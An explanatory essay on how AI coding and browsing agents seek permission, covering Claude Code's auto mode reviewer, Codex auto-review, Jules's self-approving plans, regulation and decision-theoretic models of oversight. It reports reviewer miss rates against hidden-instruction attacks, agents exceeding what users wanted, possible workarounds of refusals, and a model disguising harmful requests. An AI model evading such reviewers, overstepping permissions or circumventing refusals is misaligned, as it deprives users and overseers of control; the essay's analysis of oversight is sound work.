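Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called this default "purposefully conservative" but said it kept people from starting a large task and walking away. Auto mode, which uses an automated reviewer instead of asking the user, began as an optional research preview.

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though some got a one-time question about switching. By late November, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, current versions of Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan when opened in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Sessions still start in manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law.

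The change is also reaching people who don't write code. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

In auto mode, Claude Code sorts each action in a fixed order:

1. It applies the user's standing rules. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule produces a prompt, and a narrow "allow" rule usually lets the action through. Very broad "allow" rules, such as one for any Python program, don't count in auto mode.
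2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without review.
3. It sends almost everything else, including most shell commands, to the automated reviewer.

By default, the reviewer blocks actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage, changing a production system, and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. If the reviewer fails to produce a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

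For ordinary edits in the project folder, auto mode amounts to an announcement without a veto if the user is watching the screen, and to act-then-report if they aren't. This is reasonable for most code, because programmers usually keep earlier versions and can compare them, but it is riskier for documents that nobody has backed up.

### How good is the reviewer?

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer works in two stages. A quick first check gives only a yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the reviewer reasons through the case before deciding. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving an action.

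Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the full process missed 17% of a separate set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. That is about nine misses in a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

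In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were designed to be hard to catch, so neither figure measures how often the reviewer fails in ordinary use.

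Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. The low refusal rate in its experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that few people check that carefully, at least when they have nothing of their own at stake.

### What happens after a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. The user gets a notification and can approve the blocked action from a list.

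Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. If the user approves the action, auto mode turns back on. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would add up to 20 blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions. Anthropic says repeated blocks happen mostly because the reviewer lacks information about a company's own systems, which an administrator can supply.

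Auto mode would also have helped with part of what went wrong in Summer Yue's inbox. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", auto mode's reviewer blocks any deployment until the user lifts the restriction. The agent can't lift it by deciding the user has probably finished reviewing.

However, the reviewer finds such restrictions by rereading the conversation, so compaction can remove them too. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

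### Codex still sends requests to a person by default

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers a similar reviewer, called auto-review, but doesn't use it by default. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area that limits which files and networks it can reach. It can edit files and run routine commands there without asking. It asks before going outside the sandbox, for example to use the internet, and those requests go to the user unless the user chooses auto-review.

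*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's own use. Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox, and auto-review approved 713 of the other 720. For the seven it rejected, Codex found a safer way in four cases and asked a person in three. People therefore had to answer three questions instead of 720.

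Auto-review saves a lot of work, but that doesn't show it is safe, because a reviewer that approved everything would save even more. Trębacz and colleagues therefore also tested it on constructed cases. It rejected 90.3% of actions in which an agent had gone too far, and 99.3% of those in which an attacker's hidden instructions led the agent to leak secrets, upload data or run malicious code.

Those results don't show whether Codex's reviewer is better than Claude Code's, because the companies used different tests. Trajectory Labs, paid by Anthropic, tested both products on the same hidden-instruction attacks. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with auto-review. Most of that gap came from the models. Without a reviewer, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against recent Claude models, compared with 19.03%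 against OpenAI's. Auto-review therefore stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. These figures may be out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published them.

Codex is stricter than Claude Code about repeated refusals. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. It stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a single retry of a rejected action, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

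Auto-review checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so an agent could damage files inside it without triggering a review. Improving Auto-review's judgement would not fix this. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent.

In other products, reviewers can interrupt people more often. Cursor's *Auto-review* reports that its reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of conversations with its coding agent include at least one interruption.

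### What became of watch mode?

OpenAI has also tried requiring users to be present while an agent acts. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* reported that ChatGPT agent, which could operate websites on a user's behalf, had a watch mode that paused it when the user became inactive. In OpenAI's browser, Atlas, the agent would similarly pause on certain sensitive sites to make sure the user was watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*.

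Watch mode let a user who was watching interrupt the agent, which was safer than letting it continue unwatched. But it gave no countdown before each action, so a click might already have taken effect by the time the user intervened.

OpenAI has discontinued both products. Its *ChatGPT agent* directs users to a newer product, ChatGPT Work, and its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026.

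ChatGPT Work can use a browser that runs on OpenAI's computers and continues after the user leaves the conversation. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes ChatGPT as designed to ask before an action that may be hard to undo or may create a financial, legal or other commitment. The task then pauses until the user confirms. This suits a user who is away better than watch mode did, since the agent can still do the harmless parts of a job. But it works only if ChatGPT recognises a consequential action before taking it.

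Users can also choose how often ChatGPT asks for permission. By default, it is set to "Always ask" before using a website, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*. For connected apps such as email, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists choices ranging from allowing one action to allowing all low-risk actions. In some cases, users can allow supported actions without further prompts.

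### A plan that approves itself

Google's coding agent, Jules, is the clearest current example of notice-then-act. Jules writes a plan before it changes any code, and the user can question, revise or approve it. If the user leaves the page, the plan is eventually approved automatically when a timer runs out, so there is "no need to babysit", according to Google's guide *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. The guide doesn't state how long the timer runs, so users can't learn from it how long they have to object. Google does advise users to turn on notifications so that they know when a plan is ready.

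Jules's timer keeps running while the user is away, so a plan is approved if they don't respond in time. This is more acceptable for a coding plan than for a deletion, because Jules works on a copy of the project in a virtual machine. A bad plan will mostly waste time if the user checks the finished code before adding it to the project.

In January 2026 Google added a second agent to its coding agent, Jules, to criticise and improve plans that Jules carries out without a person's approval. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates. A critic can find a missing step in a plan, but it may not detect that the user has changed their mind about the whole project.

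### When a request goes unanswered

Products differ widely in what they do when the user doesn't reply:

| Request | What happens if nobody answers |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work wants to take an action that needs approval during a task triggered by a new email | The task pauses until the user reviews the action |
| Claude Code, in auto mode in a terminal, wants to delete a critical folder | The software refuses after two minutes |
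| Claude Code, running in manual mode with no way to ask, needs approval | The software refuses at once |
| Cursor's agent wants to switch to another mode, such as planning | The request expires after 15 seconds and counts as refused |
| Jules wants to start on a plan and the user has left | A timer approves the plan |

The pause in the first row comes from OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. It is the simplest form of ask-first, but one unanswered question may stall a task all night.

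Claude Code avoids that problem with a two-minute countdown, which keeps the agent working without treating silence as consent. When a command would delete, for example, the user's home folder, Claude Code asks the user and starts the countdown. Pressing any key stops the countdown and keeps the question open. If nobody answers, Claude Code tells the agent that it can't delete the folder, and the agent carries on with something else. After three unanswered questions, Claude Code immediately refuses further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message.

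But a refusal is not always the cautious outcome. In *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a thread on Cursor's forum, users complained about the 15-second limit for answering the agent's request to switch into planning. If the request expires while the user is looking at another program, the agent receives a message that the user rejected the switch. It may then start work without the plan the user wanted to see.

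The agent also gets false information in this case, because nobody rejected anything. Software should report an unanswered request as unanswered, so the agent can choose a safe way to continue or ask again later.

### Do experienced users watch their agents?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people used Claude Code when it still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

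Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but people who have turned off approval also need to interrupt more because they can no longer stop an action by refusing permission.

Interruptions could become more common without anyone becoming more watchful, if people approve each action in fewer turns. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't, and that experience changes neither rate. If the share of turns without approval rises from 20% to 40%, interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns. This probably explains part of the observed increase, but the assumed gap of 20 percentage points between the two rates seems too wide for it to explain the whole increase.

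The reasons for interrupting are also more ordinary than "active monitoring" suggests. People supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32% of cases, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In other cases, people had all the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the categories don't show how many.

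These figures are therefore good evidence that some experienced users pay attention at least sometimes. They don't show that people notice dangerous actions. In the other 91% of turns, the user may have watched every step or been away from the screen.

The length of a turn affects how useful monitoring can be. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In the earlier example, an owner who was already watching needed 37 seconds to stop an agent, so the same delay would stop a median turn only about eight seconds before it ended. The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They leave plenty of time to intervene, but few people will watch a terminal for that long.

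Anthropic also analysed nearly a million separate tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that made 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. In reality, an agent that answers customers' emails will take many such actions, while one that summarises documents may take none. The percentages are rough because Claude made all these classifications and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data.

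Agents also stop themselves, and on complex tasks Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. About 11% of its stops were to request approval or confirmation, and 35% were to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic called such stops an important kind of oversight. Yet auto mode now nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's request depends on them. A reviewer can block a dangerous command, but it doesn't ask the user which of two harmless plans they prefer.

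### What practitioners say they do

Salerno and colleagues surveyed software practitioners, and 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, which supports Anthropic's interpretation. But 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. These figures add up to 109.4%, so at least 9% of respondents do both, presumably for different tasks. About half review the result at the end, and about half set limits beforehand.

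Just under half of survey respondents said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Users in general may be less careful than these figures suggest, since people who volunteer for a survey about permissions probably care more about them than most.

About three quarters of respondents said they check more closely when an agent requests to write or delete something or to gain wider powers. Nearly a quarter said they would never let an agent delete files. A company could use these preferences to decide which requests should trigger a prompt.

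Deadlines weaken these habits. One interviewee said that, with three hours to deliver some work, they let the agent write it and shipped it once a test passed, without reading any of it. Another simply hoped the agent would do the right thing.

Another interviewee had the opposite problem, because refusing didn't seem to work. After he turned down several requests while debugging with Codex, the agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and he couldn't tell whether it was respecting his refusals or getting around them. OpenAI's instruction not to seek workarounds addresses this problem when the automated reviewer refuses an action, and a person who refuses one needs the same protection.

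### What developers tell their models about pausing

AI companies also publish guidance on how their models should behave in any product. Anthropic, in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, asks the model to take special care with potentially destructive actions, because the moment just before such an action is usually when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. Since waiting can waste a lot of time on long tasks, Claude should also look for ways to keep working, such as asking a person a question while continuing, or making its choices clear and reversible.

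OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, takes a similar approach. The model should favour limiting side effects and choosing steps that are easy to reverse, and it should check with the user before doing something that could have serious consequences.

Both companies want the model to ask before destructive actions and allow it more freedom elsewhere. Under this guidance, an agent handling the 200 emails could sort them and, if the user had asked, move the newsletters to the trash, but it should ask before permanently deleting anything.

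But such guidance is an instruction, not a gate, so it is most useful where no gate exists or where the gate's designers missed a case.

### What does Article 14 require?

The human oversight rule in the European Union's AI Act, Article 14, applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, report that the EU has delayed this and the other obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists as sensitive, such as recruitment, and the later one covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

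Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but they aren't necessarily high-risk. Article 14 would normally cover an agent that rejects job applicants, but not one that tidies someone's personal inbox.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

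- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or something similar

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each action, so notice-then-act could satisfy Article 14, depending on the details. Suppose a recruitment agent announces at two o'clock that it will reject 200 applicants at three unless the recruiter objects. If each application takes two minutes to check, the recruiter can check only 30 before the deadline. A veto over the rest would be hard to describe as effective oversight. A week's notice, with a reason for each rejection and a working stop button, would be much more likely to comply.

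An ask-first design wouldn't automatically comply either. A recruiter who clicks "Reject all" after ten seconds has approved the rejections without overseeing them, and Article 14 mentions overreliance.

The Act requires something close to ask-first in one case. When a high-risk system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, generally nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply in areas such as policing and border control if it is disproportionate under the law. Where it does apply, a countdown can't replace the two confirmations.

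The recipient of the notice also matters. A system like Michigan's, which decides whether to reclaim welfare benefits, would probably count as high-risk in Europe. Michigan's ten-day questionnaire went to the accused person, but Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. Writing to claimants would not satisfy that article unless a trained official could also see the case and stop the decision.

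Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. They have a point, because an agent can take hundreds of actions before its overseer has understood the first one. But the requirement for effective oversight gives regulators grounds to question a design in which the person nominally in charge can't keep up. The provider might have to slow the agent down, send its decisions out in batches, or make it ask permission for the serious ones.

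### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It calls for organisations to define checkpoints at which an agent needs a person's approval, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. It also suggests a checkpoint when an agent behaves unusually, for instance by trying to use a database that its job doesn't require.

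The framework recognises that people may approve requests carelessly. It recommends short requests with enough context for a decision, training for the people who answer them, and regular checks on whether the oversight works. An organisation could check this by planting a few bad requests, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest.

Notice-then-act wouldn't meet the recommendation at these checkpoints, because silence isn't approval. An organisation following the framework could still use it for the many actions below the threshold. With the 200 emails, the agent could announce that it will move newsletters to the trash tomorrow, but it should have to wait for a "yes" before emptying the trash.

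## How should the design be chosen for a given action?

Under Singapore's framework, each organisation decides which actions are serious enough for a checkpoint. Anyone who sets up an email agent faces the same decision on a smaller scale. Researchers have studied this problem since the 1990s, and most of their methods weigh the disruption of interrupting a person against the harm of a mistake.

### Two thresholds for a calendar assistant

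*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an experimental assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to add something to their calendar. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was in between, LookOut asked the person before acting. If it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the person could correct and save.

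The two thresholds come from comparing average costs. Let *g* be the probability that the person wants help. Suppose, with invented figures, that unwanted help costs 10 points and failing to give wanted help costs 6. Asking costs 1 point if the person wants help and 2 if they don't. The average costs are:

- Do nothing: 6*g*
- Ask: *g* + 2(1 − *g*)
- Act: 10(1 − *g*)

Doing nothing has the lowest expected loss when *g* is below 29%, and acting has the lowest when *g* is above 89%. Horvitz points out that these thresholds should change with the circumstances. An unwanted window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work. If the loss from the window doubles to 20, the assistant should act only above 95%. Someone in a hurry loses more when help doesn't come, and if that loss doubles to 12, the assistant should start asking at 15%.

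LookOut treated silence as a no: if nobody answered its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Even when it acted, the person had to save the appointment, and a wrong guess wasted a few seconds of their time. An agent that deletes mail can use the same method, but it needs much stricter thresholds.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) shows how strict the thresholds for acting can become for a robot that follows written instructions. It assigns a penalty of 20 to carrying out an unsafe instruction and 1 to asking about a clear one. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 2, because the person might insist. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is safe, the robot should carry it out only when it is more than 18/19 (about 95%) sure it is safe, refuse when it is less than 40% sure, and otherwise ask. In tests with three small language models, software that applied these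 penalties carried out none of 142 unsafe instructions. The tests used text descriptions of scenes, not moving robots.

### How good is the person who answers?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give a simpler rule for an agent that can either act or hand the decision to a person. The agent should act only if its probability of being right is at least:

*1 − cost of asking / cost of an error*

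If a question costs $3 and an error costs $1,000, the confidence threshold is 99.7%, so an agent that is 98% sure should ask. But this rule assumes the person always decides correctly.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that assumption for an agent that can pass its work to a more senior one. At the last step of a task, the senior agent's probability of being right replaces the 1 in the formula. If that probability is 95%, the threshold falls to 94.7%, and the agent that is 98% sure should go ahead. The advice reverses, even though the stakes are the same, because this reviewer makes more mistakes than the agent does.

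A person who only approves or refuses actions, rather than redoing the work as a senior agent might, can still help even if they miss half of all bad actions, provided that they rarely refuse good ones.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed comparing a person with a machine by how often each misses a real failure and how often each raises a false alarm. The comparison also depends on the benefits and harms of their decisions and the probability of a failure.

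Suppose a person misses half of an agent's bad actions and wrongly refuses 1% of the good ones, while an automated reviewer misses 10% and wrongly blocks 5%. A missed bad action costs $1,000 and a wrongly blocked good one costs $10. If 2% of actions are bad, the person's mistakes cost $10.10 per action on average and the reviewer's cost $2.49. If one action in 10,000 is bad, the person's mistakes cost 15 cents and the reviewer's cost 51 cents, because false alarms now cost more in total than misses. The two costs are equal when about one action in 1,000 is bad. Adding $3 per action for the person's time would make the reviewer cheaper in both cases, which is a good argument for having software check routine actions.

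### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine built to serve a person has reason to let that person stop it. In the game, a robot can act immediately without giving the person a chance to stop it, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the person but isn't sure what that is.

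Suppose an action has a 90% chance of gaining the person $10 and a 10% chance of costing them $50. If the robot acts at once, the average gain is $4. If it waits and the person always judges correctly, they stop the action when it would be harmful, and the average gain is $9. Waiting can never do worse than acting at once with such a person, because they stop only harmful actions.

Real people sometimes fail to stop bad actions and sometimes stop good ones. Let *d* be the chance that the person stops a bad action and *e* the chance that they stop a good one. Waiting is then worth 9(1 − *e*) − 5(1 − *d*), which is better than acting when 5*d* is greater than 9*e*. A person who stops half of the bad actions is worth waiting for if they stop fewer than about 28% of the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone would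 be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

The robot's uncertainty about what the person wants also matters. A robot that is overconfident will be hard to correct, while one with too little confidence will be of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which a robot dealing with an imperfect person leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about that person's preferences.

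The game leaves out important considerations for choosing between designs. It assumes that the person always sees the robot's plan and either stops it or lets it go ahead, and that waiting for the person has no downside. Because the person is never away, ask-first and notice-then-act are the same design in this game.

### A question that leaves out the important part

The person in the off-switch game knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, changed this. In one example, an agent has some code for deleting files and knows whether it suits an old or a new operating system. Only the person knows which system their computer runs. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these results:

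| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (nothing gets deleted) | +5 |

If the agent always asks "May I run the code?", a person with the old system should refuse, because running it gives them an average result of −1. A person with the new system should agree. The average over all four cases is then +1. It rises to +1.75 if the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code.

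This is a reasonable argument for sometimes acting without permission, but the agent can do better by asking and saying which code it has. The person can then approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of +2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can tell a rational person everything it knows, the person can make every decision with no loss. The result assumes that reading and answering take no time or effort, so it doesn't justify a very long prompt.

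A good question is also useful only if someone considers it. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an agent chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while a person chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. If the agent asks and the person has chosen to trust, the action goes ahead as if the agent had never asked.

### What does each design cost?

These models mostly compare acting with asking. The calculation below adds notice-then-act and act-then-report. Its figures are illustrative, and the results matter less than what changes them.

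Suppose an action is bad with probability *p* = 0.02, and a bad action does *H* = $1,000 of harm. Without oversight, the average harm is $20 per action.

- Ask-first costs $3 in attention and delay. The owner refuses a bad action with probability *d*, so the average cost is 3 + *p*(1 − *d*)*H*.
- Notice-then-act costs $0.70, because the owner can ignore most notices. The owner vetoes a bad action in time with probability *v*, so the average cost is 0.70 + *p*(1 − *v*)*H*.
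- Act-then-report costs $0.20. The owner undoes a bad action in time with probability *u*, at a cost of *R* = $20, so the average cost is 0.20 + *p*[(1 − *u*)*H* + *uR*].

Let *d* be 0.5, *u* be 0.8 and *v* be 0.3, which is close to the chance worked out earlier for a five-minute window. The first row of the table shows the results, and the other rows change one thing at a time.

| Situation | Ask-first | Notice-then-act | Act-then-report |
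|---|---|---|---|
| Figures as above | $13.00 | $14.70 | $4.52 |
| Nobody can undo the action | $13.00 | $14.70 | $20.20 |
| The owner refuses only 13.6% of bad actions | $20.28 | $14.70 | $4.52 |
| The owner is away | Only the delay and the lost benefit of good actions | $20.70 | $4.52 if the owner can still undo the action on returning; otherwise $20.20 |

The 13.6% is the refusal rate of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment. An owner that inattentive would probably also miss more notices.

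### What decides the ranking?

The choice depends most on whether the action can be reversed. Reporting is better than asking as long as the owner undoes more than about 37% of bad actions in time. If nobody can undo them, reporting is worse than either alternative.

For an irreversible action, the choice between asking and announcing depends on how many more bad actions asking would stop. Asking costs $2.30 more in attention and delay, so with $20 of average harm at stake, asking is worthwhile if it stops at least 11.5 percentage points more of the bad actions. If asking stops half of them (*d* = 0.5), announcing is better only if it stops more than 38.5% (*v* > 0.385). In the five-minute window example, the owner would have to see about 81% of notices in time, instead of 60%, for announcing to be better.

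An agent that is going to act without asking permission should usually give some warning, because even a poor chance to veto the action is better than none. If the action is irreversible, giving notice beforehand is worthwhile compared with reporting it afterward if the notice stops one bad action in 40.

Asking can also cost more than it saves. At a refusal rate of 13.6%, it prevents $2.72 of harm and costs $3, so the owner would do slightly better by letting the agent act without asking. The same is true when bad actions are very rare. If one in 2,000 is bad, the average harm is only 50 cents, which is less than the $3 cost of asking.

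When the owner is away, announcing is better than asking only if a good action is worth more than about $21 and would lose that value if delayed. Few tidying jobs meet this condition.

### What the calculation leaves out

*H* has to include everyone's losses, because the harm may fall on people other than the owner. Suppose an email that names clients would, if misdirected, cost the owner $100 in embarrassment and the clients $5,000. If 2% of such emails are misdirected, an owner who counts only their own loss sees an average harm of $2 and decides that a $3 question isn't worth asking. Counting the clients' losses raises the average harm to $102, so the question is clearly worth asking.

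Two actions with the same expected loss can also have very different worst outcomes. A 2% chance of losing $1,000 and a one-in-50,000 chance of losing $1 million both have an expected loss of $20, but the second could bankrupt the owner. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value, and one sensible alternative is to require approval whenever the largest possible loss is more than the owner could bear.

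The calculation also overstates the cost of asking and announcing, because it lets the owner undo mistakes only under act-then-report. An owner who approves a bad action can often undo it later too. If the agent reports after every action under all three designs, asking costs $5.36 and announcing costs $3.92, which makes announcing the cheapest design for a reversible action.

That small advantage depends on the owner's mistakes being independent. Somebody who overlooked the lawyer's emails in the notice will probably overlook them in the report. If people who let a bad action through would later undo it 75% of the time instead of 80%, announcing with a report becomes slightly worse than reporting alone. A second check by the same person therefore catches fewer mistakes than multiplying the probabilities suggests. A check by a second person, or by software that works differently from the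 agent, would catch more.

Requests also affect each other. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) warned that automation changes what people do rather than just replacing part of it, so a designer can't measure *d* once and treat it as fixed. Suppose an owner who gets ten serious requests a day stops half of the bad ones. The company then adds 90 trivial requests a day, and the owner gets tired and stops only 30% of the bad ones. This adds an average of $40 of harm in total across the ten serious requests, or 44 cents for each trivial request, on top of the $3 that each one costs to answer.

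False alarms cause a related problem called the cry-wolf effect, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually wrong. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, rare hazards make this worse, because a system that must miss very few of them will raise many false alarms. A request for permission isn't exactly an alarm, but an owner who says yes to nearly every request similarly learns to approve them without much thought.

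### Agents that misjudge their own risk

One possible source of *p* is the agent, because it knows most about what it is doing. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well eight language models judged when to hand a decision to a person, in tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals.

The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. They also differed widely in how sure they had to be before acting. GPT-5-mini acted more often than not once its accuracy reached about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, needed about 91%. A company that replaced one with the other could change how often its agent asked for help, even if it kept all its settings the same.

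Telling a model how much worse an error is than asking did not reliably fix this. When the researchers told Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, that an error was four times as bad as asking, its share of correct decisions rose only from 62% to 64%. It reached 79% when the model could also reason at length before deciding. Training on worked examples made its decisions almost perfect, but only when the prompt supplied an accuracy figure. Without one, the model made up its own, and the share fell to about 84%. Newer models may do better, but an owner can't assume so without testing them.

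If an agent estimates the risk of an irreversible action at one in 1,000 when it is really one in 50, reporting looks like the cheapest design, at $1.20 against $3.50 for asking. Reporting actually costs $20.20 and asking costs $13.00, so the agent's overconfidence costs its owner $7.20 each time.

### A procedure for sorting actions

An owner will rarely know *p*, *d*, *v* or *u* precisely. It is easier to find out whether an action can be undone, whether it can wait, and whether anyone is there. These facts suggest four steps:

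1. **Check whether the owner can undo it.** If they can restore everything that matters, without anyone else having relied on the change, and will see the report in time, the agent should act and then report.
2. **If they can't, check whether it can wait.** If waiting does little harm, the agent should ask first and leave the question open until somebody answers.
3. **If it can't wait, check whether someone is there.** If a person is present and has time to judge the action, the agent should announce it, count down and accept a veto.
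4. **If nobody is there, or there is no time, look for prior approval.** The agent should take only the kinds of emergency action that the owner has approved in advance, and announce them as it acts. Without such approval, it should keep trying to reach someone.

Before the first step, it helps to look for a milder version of the action. When LookOut couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it showed the person the relevant week instead of guessing. An email agent can archive a doubtful message instead of deleting it. With a milder action, the agent can often report what it did instead of asking permission first.

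The surrounding software should decide whether an action needs an announcement or permission, using facts such as which command the agent has called and who will receive the result. The agent's own doubts should only make the treatment stricter. It can ask about a routine deletion that it thinks looks odd, but it should still have to ask before a permanent deletion even when it feels sure.

Under this procedure, notice-then-act suits fairly few actions. It suits urgent actions that are hard to undo, if a capable person is watching. It can also suit reversible actions that would be a nuisance to undo, if the owner has said they will be available. Most of an email agent's work falls under reporting or asking.

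A long task also raises the question of when to check steps that are each harmless on their own. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will get all ten steps of a ten-step task right only 35% of the time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a method that decides when to check by weighing the time a check takes against the time people would otherwise spend finding a mistake and having the agent redo later steps.

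In a test of this approach, 48 people supervised simulated agents doing jobs such as online shopping and image editing. Checking at the chosen points took 229 seconds per task on average, versus 265 seconds for checking only at the end. The extra checks saved about 29% of the time when the agent made its mistake early, but made the task 4.5% slower when the mistake came late. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the extra checks.

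The method accounts only for time, so it could skip a check just before the agent sends an irreversible payment. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems might require checks before high-stakes actions, no matter how accurate the agent seems. An owner could use the procedure above for the dangerous steps and the time-based method to space out checks on the rest.

### A calendar change

If an agent is going to move its owner's gym session from Tuesday to Wednesday, it should make the change and then report it, because nobody else is affected and the owner can move the session back in seconds. Suppose 5% of such changes are wrong, and a wrong one costs $30 if the owner doesn't notice and $1 if they do. With the same values of *d*, *v* and *u* as before, reporting costs $0.54, announcing costs $1.75 and asking costs $3.75.

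Moving a meeting with six colleagues is different, even though the command may look almost the same. Once the invitation goes out, people start rearranging their days, and moving the meeting back disrupts them again. The agent should find a time that suits everyone, prepare the invitation and ask before sending it. A simple standing rule could separate the two cases by whether the event has other participants.

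### A payment

Suppose an agent is ready to pay a $1,000 invoice that is due on Friday and carries a $25 late fee. A bank transfer can be hard to recover, so the agent should normally ask before paying. It can do all the preparation first and put the recipient, the amount and any change in the bank details at the top of the request.

If the owner doesn't answer by Friday, the right choice depends on how likely the payment is to be wrong. If the owner has paid the supplier at the same account every month for years, the chance might be one in 1,000. Paying after a notice the owner hasn't seen would then cost $1.70 on average, much less than the late fee. An owner could reasonably write a standing rule that lets the agent make this payment after a day's notice.

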